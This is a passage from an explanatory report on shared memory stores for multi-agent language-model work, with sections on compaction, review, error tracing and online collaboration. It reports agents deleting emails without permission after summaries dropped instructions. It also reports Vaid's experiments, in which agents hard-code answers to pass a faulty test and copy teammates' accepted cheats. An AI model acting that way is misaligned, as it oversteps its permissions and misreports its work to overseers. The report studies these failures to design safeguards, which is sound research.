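A store can have a one-page summary of the whole investigation, a paragraph on each topic, and the entries themselves. A worker reads the one-page summary first, then opens only what it needs. Each line of a summary should cite the numbers of the entries it is based on, so that a worker can look them up.

The writer of a summary has to decide what will matter before knowing what readers will ask. Two different histories, H₁ and H₂, can produce the same summary, which *KVMem* (2026) writes as C(H₁) = C(H₂), where C is the summarizing step. A reader then can't tell from the summary which history is the true one. For example, "The log has a timing problem" could summarize a clock that ran an hour fast or an hour slow. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries lose exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first.

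Agents on long tasks regularly summarize their own work to free up space, a step known as compaction, and these summaries can also lose instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the prompt asked the agents to keep constraints. Each summary drew on the one before it, so a dropped rule rarely came back.

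Salle and colleagues also found that, in 44 real sessions between people and coding agents, summaries dropped 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from its files, but a ban on touching something may exist only in the conversation. In the accident investigation, "keep opinions on the cause sealed until round four" is the kind of rule a summary would drop.

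When a summary omits an instruction, nobody may notice until a worker does something it shouldn't. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13.

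In Wang and colleagues' main tests, the summarizers kept 17% of such constraints, while Salle and colleagues found that 81% survived in the real sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models and planted each constraint in about 100,000 tokens of other text, so their figure probably overstates the loss in ordinary work with the best models. They kept more than 90% by having a separate program extract the constraints and attach them to the summary. Workers can do the same by hand in the accident store by keeping a short page of rules that nobody is allowed to paraphrase.

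The right time to summarize depends on the task. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) compared agents whose context was compacted a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a task. As compaction came later, scores on search tasks fell from 52.9% to 34.6%, while scores on coding tasks rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. This may be because a coding agent's progress is already saved in its files, while a searching agent accumulates findings that exist only in the text it has to compress. An investigation resembles search, so workers should post findings as they make them instead of leaving everything for a final summary.

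To measure what a summary has left out, the parent can pick ten questions that the entries answer and give them to a worker who has only the summary. If the worker can't answer one, such as whether the clock was fast or slow, the summary needs another line.

### Subscriptions and search

A worker can subscribe to the kinds of entry it wants, and a program then delivers new entries that match, much as the monitor did in Hearsay-II. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in language-model agents, describes a version in which a router selects the part of the shared memory each agent sees, based on the agent's role and within a token budget.

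A worker that subscribes to only some kinds of entries will miss any relevant entry its subscription doesn't cover. The worker can't tell a missed entry from no news, so nobody may notice until rounds later, when two entries contradict each other or a worker repeats a check that another has already done.

A random sample can reveal such misses earlier. If, after the first round, each of the ten workers reads five random entries from the 90 its siblings have posted, in addition to those that match its subscription, and marks any it should have received, the parent has 50 readings from which to estimate how often the subscriptions fail. This adds 250 tokens per worker each round. It is a poor way to deliver a particular fact, since worker 7 has only a 5 in 90, or 6%, chance of seeing the entry about the clock.

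Search works better when a worker already has a question. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) stored long documents as files and let agents open parts of them with ordinary search and reading commands. On seven benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 percentage points lower and 40 points higher this way than with the whole input in its context, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1 to 31 points higher. On most tasks, the amount of text the agents went through didn't grow in proportion to the length of the documents. For three open models, generating a token also cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

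Belcak and colleagues use an agent that tosses coins to show why search should accompany summaries. A fixed-length summary must eventually lose some of the results, and the agent can't then report them. If the full record stays searchable, the agent can look them up. OpenAI's coding tool Codex previously relied on repeated summaries, but with GPT-6 Astra it can keep notes and search its earlier context.

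But a searchable record helps only a worker who suspects that something is missing, and Worker 7 has no reason to search for faulty clocks. Salle and colleagues saved a full copy of the agent's context before each summary and told the agent where to find it. On a benchmark of reproducing research papers, two models did about as well as they had without the copy, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

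A search, like a monitor, can miss an entry that uses a different name for the same document, and worker 7 may take an empty result to mean that nobody has found a problem. If the store keeps failed searches as open requests, it can notify worker 7 when somebody later posts a matching entry or adds another name for the log to the list of document names.

### A stated next step

The relay players did best when their predecessor had left a job they could understand without reading the rest of the notes. In the accident store, such a job could read: "Entry 12 reports that the control-room log ran an hour fast. Check this on page 24, then post corrected times for every event that rests on the log. Compare one of them with the gate records." This job is about 50 tokens long and lists everything the worker has to open.

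A worker who receives this step doesn't have to judge what matters most, so it also loses the chance to notice that the step is a mistake. Suppose worker 3 misread the note and the clock ran an hour slow. If the instruction were only "move all log times back an hour", the next worker could follow it correctly and make nine more entries wrong while the task list showed steady progress. The error would appear only when the new times failed to match other records, so the step includes a page to check and a comparison to make.

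The 41-player relay shows how long a mistake can go uncorrected when each person only has time to continue the work. A scheduler could occasionally assign someone to ignore the list of next steps and check earlier findings instead, starting with the one that most other entries depend on.

### Workers who only tidy

Some relay players spent their turns cleaning up the notes, and on at least one problem they wrote this into the document as a strategy. A worker that tidies hides duplicates, marks outdated entries and keeps the front page short, but adds no findings. LbMAS, a recent blackboard system for language-model agents, has a cleaner agent for similar work.

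Stores that only grow seem to need curation. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that they fill up with duplicates, stale advice and contradictions, which make retrieval worse. It lists the choices for each new item: add it, update or merge an existing one, mark an old one as superseded, quarantine the new one, or reject it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which append-only memories did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. In the same study, revoking the contradicted entries kept accuracy up.

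Merging entries is riskier than marking them. In *Agentsensus* (2026), a shared memory for agents in simulated stories, a program compares each new statement with the stored ones and passes the closest matches to a language model. If the model classifies two statements as equivalent, the system keeps the shorter one. Suppose two entries about an accident read "the log's clock ran an hour fast" and "the log's clock ran an hour fast until the operator reset it at 15:00". If the model wrongly classifies them as equivalent, the system keeps only the first, and workers will also subtract an hour from the times logged after 15:00, which were already right.

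Tidying can also make a claim look more certain than it was. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model, consolidation kept a claim but dropped the source's limits on how to use it. Labeling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions. A tidied entry in the accident store should therefore keep phrases such as "worker 3 only half understood this note".

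*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes current systems as alternating between keeping everything and losing rare but vital facts. It suggests holding new memories in a separate area until they pass checks for accuracy, duplication and importance. In the investigation, the importance check would have to wait until after the first round, because nobody can rank the findings before then.

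A tidier also brings back some of the problem with sending everything through the parent, because workers again depend on one reader's judgment of what they need. To reduce this risk, the tidier can be allowed to change the front page but not delete from the record, and subscriptions can run on the original entries. Worker 7 then receives entry 12 even if the tidier thought it trivial. A second worker can look for losses caused by tidying by comparing a few hidden entries with the front page each round.

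### A reading allowance for the accident store

These methods can work together within an allowance of 3,000 tokens per worker per round:

| What the worker reads | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Rules and document names, copied word for word | 300 |
| The plan and the worker's own next step | 200 |
| The front page, with current events, open disputes and entry numbers | 1,000 |
| Up to 15 entries that match its subscriptions | 750 |
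| Five entries chosen at random | 250 |
| Searches and entries opened from links | 500 |

A person could read this in nine minutes, leaving six of the 15 minutes for the work. Over the last three rounds, the ten workers would read at most 90,000 tokens. An eleventh worker, the tidier, would read the 5,000 new tokens from each completed round. That brings the total to about 105,000 tokens, roughly a third of what it takes to read everything. A human tidier would need a longer turn, since just reading 5,000 tokens takes 15 minutes.

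The front page gives the alarm time as 13:20 and cites entry 48. It leaves out the old time, which remains in entry 33 for anyone who follows the links. If the correct time is still unsettled, the page has to show both times and mark them as disputed, even though conflicting times may confuse a model, because showing only one would present it as fact.

The saved list of what each worker has read should include the entries that arrived by subscription or random sample. If worker 7 gets the timeline wrong, a reviewer can then tell whether it ignored entry 12 or never received it.

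## Reviewing contributions and containing errors

Suppose worker 3 misread the maintenance note, which was about a clock in the pump room. The control-room clock kept good time, so entry 12 is false. Even if the store records the entry's author, its page number and everyone who read it, nobody will know the entry is wrong until someone opens page 24.

People often call a store like this "auditable" without distinguishing four properties of an entry: whether it is recorded, attributed to its author, traceable to what it came from, and checked. Entry 12 has the first three, but nobody has checked it.

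Recording needs a log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, and one way to get this is with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. If every line of the log includes the hash of the line before it, anyone who alters line 12 has to alter every later line too to keep the hashes consistent. A reviewer can detect even that by keeping a copy of the latest hash where the workers can't change it.

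The store should fill in each entry's author from the account that posted it, so that workers can't choose the identity attached to their entries. For language-model agents, the log should also record the model, its instructions and the session, because "worker 3" in the second round may be a new session with no memory of the first.

To trace an entry, a reviewer needs support links like those in Hearsay-II and a record of what the worker read. The links give only the worker's own account of where the entry came from. If the worker picked up an assumption from another worker's entry and didn't cite it, the reviewer can discover this only from the reading record.

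Checking an entry requires a reviewer with enough time and a record of what they did, since "checked" might mean only that a program accepted the entry's format. A useful record would be "Worker 9 compared entry 12 with page 24 in round 2, and the note is about a different clock."

### How long a review takes

Over four rounds, the ten workers write 40 contributions of 500 tokens each. That makes 20,000 tokens, or 15,000 words, which a person can read in an hour at 250 words a minute. The contributions of a hundred workers would take ten hours to read.

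A false entry usually reads as well as a true one, so most of a reviewer's work is comparing entries with their sources. If each contribution consists of ten short entries and each comparison takes two minutes, checking all 400 entries takes 13 hours and 20 minutes. For a hundred workers, it takes 133 hours.

A random sample is a good way to estimate how many entries are wrong. If 20 of the 400 are wrong, a sample of 40 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the store, so a store written by a hundred workers doesn't need a larger sample than one written by ten. But sampling is a poor way to find one particular mistake, because this sample would include entry 12 only 10% of the time. The sample can also contain no errors when many entries are wrong. If 27 were wrong, this would happen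 about one time in 20.

The reviewer can instead start from the final account of the accident and check only the entries that support it. The account's conclusion about the order of the alarm and the valve depends on six entries: 49, 48, 34, 32, 31 and 12. Checking them takes 12 minutes and exposes worker 3's misreading. If the account depends on eight conclusions, each supported by six entries, the reviewer has at most 48 entries to check.

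| Method | Ten workers | 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Read every entry | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Compare every entry with its source | 13 hours 20 minutes | 133 hours |
| Compare a random 40 entries with their sources | 1 hour 20 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Compare the 48 entries behind the final account with their sources | 1 hour 36 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes, if the account is no longer |

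Checking the support is the best use of the reviewer's time here, but it can't reveal what is missing. If worker 7 never saw entry 12 in the original version of the story, where the clock did run fast, it would wrongly conclude from pages 63 and 68 that the valve closed before the alarm. The reviewer would open both pages, find the exact times worker 7 reported, and approve the conclusion. To catch this error, the reviewer also has to search the store for other entries about the same documents and for entries that conflict with the account. The reviewer can spend any remaining time on a random sample.

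### Withdrawing what rested on a mistake

Once a reviewer has rejected entry 12, somebody has to find everything that depended on it. Jon Doyle, a computer scientist at MIT, described a program for this in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). The program gives every belief a status, "in" if there is currently good reason to hold it and "out" if there isn't. Each belief comes with one or more justifications, and a justification can list beliefs that must be in and beliefs that must be out. For the accident store, some of the justifications would be:

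- Entry 33, the alarm at 14:20, is in if entry 31 is in and entry 12 is out.
- Entry 48, the alarm at 13:20, is in if entries 31 and 12 are both in.
- Entry 35, the valve before the alarm, is in if entries 33 and 34 are both in.
- Entry 49, the alarm before the valve, is in if entries 48 and 34 are both in.

Before worker 3 posts entry 12, the program marks entries 33 and 35 as "in". When entry 12 arrives, the program marks 33 as "out", along with 35, which depends on it, and marks 48 and 49 as "in". If the reviewer then finds that the note was about the pump-room clock, the program marks entry 12 as "out" and switches the other four back. Nobody has to redo the reasoning, because the program never deleted anything.

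A belief with two justifications survives the loss of one. If the gate records also put the alarm at 13:20, entry 48 stays in after entry 12 goes out. The reviewer then has to resolve the conflict between the log and the gate records. Doyle's program also rejects circular support, so two entries can't keep each other in when nothing else supports either of them. When it finds a contradiction, it traces the conflicting beliefs back to their assumptions and withdraws one of those assumptions. In an accident investigation a person should make that choice, because the program can detect that the assumptions conflict but not which of them is false.

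Stale marking, which Ought proposed for its trees of questions, only prompts someone to recheck the dependent work. Truth maintenance recalculates that work's status at once, but it requires workers to write justifications precise enough for a program to apply. The condition on entry 33 would need to be general, such as "unless somebody reports a fault in the log's clock", because worker 7 wrote the entry before entry 12 existed.

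Some conclusions don't have such clear justifications. Suppose worker 5 reads 30 entries and concludes that the operator was careless. If it lists all 30 as necessary, the program will withdraw the conclusion whenever someone corrects a trivial detail in one of them. If it lists only three, the program may keep the conclusion despite corrections that should have undermined it. It is safer to mark conclusions like this for review than to let a program decide whether to withdraw them.

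### Checking every edit before it takes effect

A program can reject an edit that is malformed or that the worker had no permission to make, even if it can't check a factual claim in the edit, such as that a clock ran fast. *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents never write to the shared store directly. An agent proposes an edit in a standard format that names the exact field to change, and an ordinary program called the kernel decides whether to apply it.

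Before work starts, one agent draws up a blueprint for the task. It sets out the fields in the store, which parts each worker may read and write, how much text each worker receives, and which changes trigger which worker. For example, a worker that collects evidence can add evidence records, but only a verifier can change the status of a claim. Workers normally can't delete anything.

The kernel checks an edit's format and the worker's permissions, then applies the edit to a temporary copy of the store. If the copy still satisfies the rules in the blueprint, the edit becomes part of the real store. An edit can also include a condition, such as "only if this field still has the value I read", which works like a version check.

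For each accepted edit, the log records the worker, the event that activated it, the edit, a hash of the text the worker was given, and a hash of the resulting store. A reviewer can replay the accepted edits up to any point without running the language models again, and can use the first hash to confirm what text a worker was given. The log also records rejected edits and the reasons for rejection, but these edits never enter the shared store.

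Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that agents carry out through text, with a limit of 20 steps. All three systems compared used the same model and played the same 630 episodes.

| System | Tasks completed | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 84.6% | 45,500 |
| Flock, a blackboard system | 61.6% | 64,200 |
| LangGraph, a workflow system | 30.8% | 368,300 |

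PatchBoard also completed more tasks than two simpler blackboards that the researchers built as controls, so the shared store doesn't explain the whole result. Success fell most when they removed either the checked edits or the limits on what each worker saw. The smallest reading allowance they tried gave the best results. These margins may not carry over to an investigation, because household tasks suit this design (the state of a room is easy to put into fields) and the researchers configured the competing systems themselves.

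In the more informative test of reviewing, 200 faults of each type were deliberately introduced. The percentages show how often each type of fault got into the store.

| Fault | Plain blackboard | Structured blackboard | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed edit | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type of value | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Edit without permission | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim in the correct format | 70% | 66% | 43% |

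The zeros are expected, because the kernel checks for exactly those faults. False claims still got in 43% of the time. Worker 3's misreading would pass all the kernel's checks, because entry 12 is a properly formatted finding with a real page number, written by a worker with permission to add findings. On a separate set of questions that required evidence, PatchBoard's answers were about as accurate as those of the other systems.

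### Finding where a failure began

A reviewer often starts with a wrong final answer and has to find the mistake that caused it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, studied whether a language model could do this from the logs. They collected 184 failures by teams of agents and had three experts identify the decisive error in each, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led the team to succeed.

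The experts spent about 84 hours on this, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The best automated method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time. For the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step fell almost to zero. The methods were better at finding patterns across many failures, and all of them correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. That may be all a designer needs to improve the system.

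These logs contained only what the agents wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that nobody could reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21% of the 184 cases. They collected 220 new failures with complete records, including everything each agent received. With the full record, their main method found the right step 30% of the time. This fell to 17% when they hid the inputs and the description of the system. When the method could rerun the system from a suspected step to see whether a change there would have helped, it found the right step 33% of the time.

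This is the best evidence for saving what each worker read, as the accident store does, along with what it wrote.

Newer methods do much better on planted errors than on natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to compare the wording of the steps in a failed run and pick out the one that went wrong. It found the exact step in 91% of runs where researchers had planted the error, but in only 27% of Chen and colleagues' natural failures. On another set of natural failures, the right step was among its top three candidates 78% of the time, compared with 35% for choosing at random. A reviewer could use such a shortlist to decide where to look first.

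High scores in this research can also come from how people labeled the failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always blaming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. According to Duan and colleagues' figures, the same rule is right only 2% of the time on Chen and colleagues' failures, so those results don't have this problem.

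Naagarajan and Streif also replayed 596 failed runs to find the step at which success became impossible. Only 66 had one. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have reached the goal. An investigation can also fail because nobody checked the clock, and then there is no bad entry to find. The reviewer has to look for work that nobody did, starting with the tasks left in the queue.

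The best language models of late 2026 are stronger than most of those in these tests and may do better. Support links should help both human and machine reviewers by letting them search only the entries behind a wrong answer instead of the whole log.

### How fast Wikipedia repairs damage

Wikipedia is the largest test of letting people post first and reviewing their work afterwards. *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) describes how this works. An edit is visible to everyone immediately. Other editors can follow a list of all recent changes or watch particular articles, and they can quickly revert an article (restore an earlier version) using its page history.

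Obvious damage to Wikipedia articles doesn't last long. Priedhorsky and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Viégas and others, which found that when someone deleted all or nearly all of an article, half of the cases were repaired within 2.8 minutes. But the article on the journalist John Seigenthaler falsely stated for months that he had been involved in the assassination of John F. Kennedy. A false statement is harder to notice than a blank page because the reader has to know the subject or check the sources.

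In *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), the median time for another editor to revert a newcomer's edit was 105 minutes. This counts only edits reverted within 48 hours, so it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

Programs do part of this work. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) studied periods when ClueBot NG, a program that automatically reverts likely vandalism, wasn't running. Other editors and programs eventually caught what ClueBot NG would have reverted, but the average time to revert bad edits nearly doubled.

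Priedhorsky and colleagues argue for measuring damage by how many people see it. An article with 1,000 views a day gets about two views in 2.8 minutes, 73 in 105 minutes and 90,000 in three months. Views of the accident store are instead concentrated at the start of each round, when all ten workers read it. If a reviewer removes a bad entry before the next round begins, no other worker sees it. Five minutes into the round, every worker who read the entry may already have built on it. Review therefore has to happen between rounds, and reacting quickly during a round matters much less.

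### When everyone sees a bad entry

A false claim in a shared store can mislead all nine of a worker's siblings, while a false message to one sibling misleads only that sibling. The claim spreads through the same subscriptions, searches and links that are supposed to deliver useful findings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a related danger, in which one agent's cheating shows the others how to cheat. The study covers 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

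Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor code to particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer for the faulty test's input.

In the team experiments, every agent worked on a private copy of the problem but could open a shared file before submitting. The file contained the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Most versions also labeled each submission "accepted" or "rejected", depending on whether it had passed the visible tests. The agents couldn't see each other's reasoning or unfinished code. Some experiments added a team chat.

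The figures below come from several experiments with the same model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

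The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who then saw its verdict cheated anyway. With automatically assigned labels, most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked "rejected". Agents copied rejected cheats less often than accepted ones, but those who saw a rejected cheat still cheated far more often than agents who had seen no cheat.

Vaid offers two explanations, and both seem to matter. An "accepted" label works as permission, and agents often gave it as their reason for copying. When told in a single sentence that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, even though they had seen no cheat. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

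The other explanation is that the record shows agents how to cheat. An honest agent's code kept failing the faulty test, while the shared file contained code that passed. A rejection label doesn't remove that code. The automatic label also didn't reliably indicate dishonesty, because correct code failed the test and was labeled "rejected" like any other failure. Seeing honest teammates fail also encouraged some cheating. Of the agents who saw six honest failures, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who had an empty record.

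In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the unlabeled code of six neighbors. With no warnings, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating stayed at 12%.

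Warnings worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. Where the warning appeared also mattered. In one experiment, an honest agent's note above its own code in the shared file had almost no effect. In another, a chat message cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18.

The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A false fact also differs from a cheat, because it doesn't help a stuck worker finish a task. In the accident store, the closer parallel to a cheat is a worker that writes "compared with the gate records" without opening them. If the scheduler marks that task as complete,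 the other workers can see that claiming to have checked the records is enough.

### Safeguards and what they cost

It is safest to stop a bad entry before anyone reads it. In each round, ten workers write 100 short entries, and each worker's turn lasts 15 minutes. One reviewer would need 200 minutes to check all the entries. Dividing the checks among the workers would still leave each with 20 minutes of reviewing, which is longer than a turn. In a larger group, a single reviewer would delay everyone, as Cursor's merging agent did.

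Review before posting can also discourage contributors. It reduced newcomers' productivity on English Wikipedia, according to *Accept, decline, postpone*, a 2014 study by Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker (listed in Halfaker 2020). Priedhorsky and colleagues cite work by Cosley and others suggesting that reviewing after publication eventually leads to the same quality as reviewing before it. That delay may be acceptable for an encyclopedia but too long for the investigation, which has only four rounds.

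A reviewer will also reject some good entries. Suppose 5 of the 100 entries are wrong, and the reviewer catches 80% of wrong entries but rejects 5% of correct ones. The reviewer then stops four wrong entries and about five correct ones. If one of those correct entries is a report that the clock ran fast, rejecting it causes the error that the review was meant to prevent.

It makes sense to check an entry before posting only if many others are likely to depend on it, such as a claim that a whole document is unreliable or a new time for a major event. Ten such checks take 20 minutes a round, or two minutes per worker if the workers share them. The other entries can be posted immediately and marked as unchecked.

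When a task requires judgment, asking workers for independent answers first is a safeguard that takes less effort. The accident store already does this with the three opinions on the cause, and it also improves checks. If worker 9 is given page 24 without entry 12 and asked "Which clock does this note describe, and was it fast or slow?", it can't just copy worker 3's reading. This takes a second worker's time, and it won't help if the note itself is wrong.

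Workers' independence is harder to restore once they have seen entries in the shared record. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. Among fresh agents who took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. If a bad entry has misled a language-model worker, it may be better to give the task to a new session than to tell the old one to forget what it read.

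The third safeguard is to keep rival entries visible, which protects against the reviewer's mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly rejects entry 12 and the store hides it, worker 7 has no way to find out. If the front page still marks the alarm time as disputed, someone can notice that the gate records resolve the dispute. The drawback is a longer and possibly confusing front page.

Vaid's results are a reason to treat rejected methods differently from rejected claims. A worker may need to know that someone reported a different time for the alarm, but it doesn't need to see exactly how another worker got a task marked complete without doing it. The store can keep the rejected method in the log for reviewers, as PatchBoard does with rejected edits, and give workers only a warning that names the problem. Vaid leaves for future research whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading. These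 safeguards are meant for mistakes and shortcuts, and stronger ones are needed for a worker that deliberately tries to evade review.

Vaid recommends calling work "accepted" only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. In the investigation, the reviewer can instead write what the check found, such as "matches page 24" or "not yet compared with the gate records". Workers then know how far to rely on the entry and what they would have to do to earn the same label.

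## Which benefits of informal talk survive in a written workspace

The accident store now keeps what each worker wrote, read, claimed and checked. Office talk, which usually leaves no record, lets people learn facts they didn't know to ask for, settle small questions, keep track of each other's work, speak frankly and build trust. Programmers, mathematicians and encyclopedia editors have run large projects mostly through a shared record, and their experience gives some idea of which of these benefits survive.

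### Learning from the work what to do next

Awareness of other people's work survives fairly well in open-source software, which anyone can read and change. The developers often live in different countries and rarely meet. In *Coordination without discussion*, Bolici, Howison and Crowston suggest that these developers coordinate partly by stigmergy, in which traces of earlier work prompt the next piece of work. The term comes from a 1959 study of termites, which build complex nests without a leader or a plan. Each termite adds mud to piles that others have started.

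The researchers examined two instant-messaging programs, Fire and Gaim. Howison had reconstructed 103 tasks, such as adding a feature or fixing a bug, from about two months of each project's archives. In 83 of them, one person wrote all the code. The researchers found messages between the programmers in only six of the other 20, which should have needed the most discussion. In one of the 14 tasks without messages, a developer posted a fix for two bugs without announcing it. A few days later, someone else posted a better fix with the comment "This looks much better", and the lead developer closed the bug report. In another, two developers changed the code for sending files 31 times in 25 days.

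Some of these developers may have talked without leaving a record, since they were writing chat programs and the researchers had no chat logs from the period. A later paper by the same researchers, *Stigmergic coordination in FLOSS development teams*, quotes a chat between two Fire developers. One, who had noticed a wrong date in a file and was about to fix it, asked whether the other had seen his recent changes. The other had just downloaded the latest version. This exchange supports a more modest claim, that developers expect each other to follow the code and refer to it when they do talk. *Implicit Coordination*, a case study of the Rails project, also describes earlier theories of coordination without communication as unconfirmed.

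Code suits a shared workspace unusually well because a programmer can check whether a change fits by running the program, without asking anyone. An accident timeline doesn't stop working when two of its times conflict, so the store needs monitors and reviewers to catch such problems. Readers also need to understand each change. Open-source developers try to submit one logical change at a time because a large mixed contribution, which they call a "code bomb", takes others a lot of work to interpret. Entries in the store are likewise easier to understand when they are short and make one claim each.

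The code shows little about what people are doing now or plan to do next. The accident store has claims and a plan page for this. The way open-source developers divide up work is harder to copy. *Coordination of Free/Libre Open Source Software development* reports that developers in three projects most often assigned tasks to themselves. Volunteers without deadlines can leave a tedious task until somebody wants to do it, and Howison calls this way of working slow and potentially unreliable. The investigation has only four rounds, so its scheduler has to assign the dull checks.

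### Finding what nobody knew to ask for

The best evidence on unforeseen connections comes from mathematics. In January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that many people try to solve one research problem together in the comments on his blog, a project he called Polymath. The first problem was to find a more elementary proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which mathematicians had already proved with advanced tools from another field. The theorem states that as a grid gains dimensions, the largest share of its cells one can fill without completing a certain kind of line falls towards zero.

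After 37 days, Gowers announced that he was confident the group had a proof. Nielsen reports in *Introduction to the Polymath Project and "Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers"* that 27 people had by then written about 800 mathematical comments, totalling 170,000 words. Later projects had mixed results. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a collection of participants' recollections published under the group's pseudonym, describes several of them.

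| Project | Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | An elementary proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem | Found in about six weeks |
| Polymath4 | A faster method, without randomness, for finding prime numbers | A modest partial result, without the intended improvement |
| Polymath7 | A proof of the "hot spots" conjecture for acute triangles | Stalled, though a separate publication used some of the ideas |
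| Polymath8 | A smaller gap below which infinitely many pairs of primes are known to lie | Reduced from 70,000,000 to 246, with help from an outside breakthrough |

A few people did most of the writing. Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, studied five Polymath projects that led to published papers, each with 57 to 199 contributors and 545 to 3,363 posts. In four of the five, the most active 10% of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts. Nielsen, in *On scaling up the Polymath project*, quotes Gowers, who considered the first Polymath project larger than most mathematical collaborations but not really massive.

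The computer scientists Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur analyzed Polymath1 in *The polymath project* (2011) and found that almost all participants contributed something influential. According to *How to build the global mathematics brain* (Aron, 2011), they ranked 1,228 comments by 39 people by importance to the final proof. Gowers and Terence Tao, another leading mathematician, wrote the most and were among the most highly rated. But some people who made only a few comments also had a large effect, and the importance of a contribution didn't depend on academic seniority. Jason Dyer, a schoolteacher, explored a puzzle about coins on a triangular grid. It wasn't related to the theorem in the way he and others had suspected, but his work still contributed significantly to the proof.

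Gargiulo and colleagues tried to measure such effects from the mathematical terms in each post. They calculate ν, the post's average similarity to earlier posts, with recent ones counting more, and ξ, its average similarity to later posts. Its innovation score is

I = −ξ log ν,

so a post scores well if it differs from what came before and resembles what came after. Suppose two posts both have ξ = 0.2. With natural logarithms, the post with ν = 0.1 scores 0.46 and the one with ν = 0.01 scores 0.92. Occasional contributors sometimes wrote posts that steered the work in a new direction. The score only follows vocabulary, however, so a mistaken idea that everyone discussed for weeks would also do well. The sample also leaves out the projects that stalled.

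Participants' accounts show more clearly how the connections arose. In Polymath8, the group used special functions to solve an optimization problem, and someone soon pointed out that an earlier paper had already worked out the solution. Andrew Sutherland, a researcher at MIT, was following the project as an outsider when he noticed a self-contained subproblem that suited algorithms he knew. Nobody had thought of sending it to him. His position was much like that of the surveyor who overheard a colleague's phone call, except that he read the discussion instead of hearing it.

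Making these connections took a lot of reading. At 250 words a minute, the 170,000 words of Polymath1 take 11 hours and 20 minutes to read, and mathematics usually takes longer. Someone who joined at the start could spread this over 37 days, at about 18 minutes a day. A latecomer had to read it all at once, and Cranshaw thought the chronological order of the posts made this especially hard. Gowers or Tao summarized each thread after about 100 comments.

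Readers may also fail to recognize an important comment when they see it. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues asked graduate students in applied mathematics to identify comments that participants had marked as highlights. The best computer programs, using mainly the style and wording of the comments, did about as well as the students. People who use a store therefore can't rely on an early reader to pick out everything that will matter.

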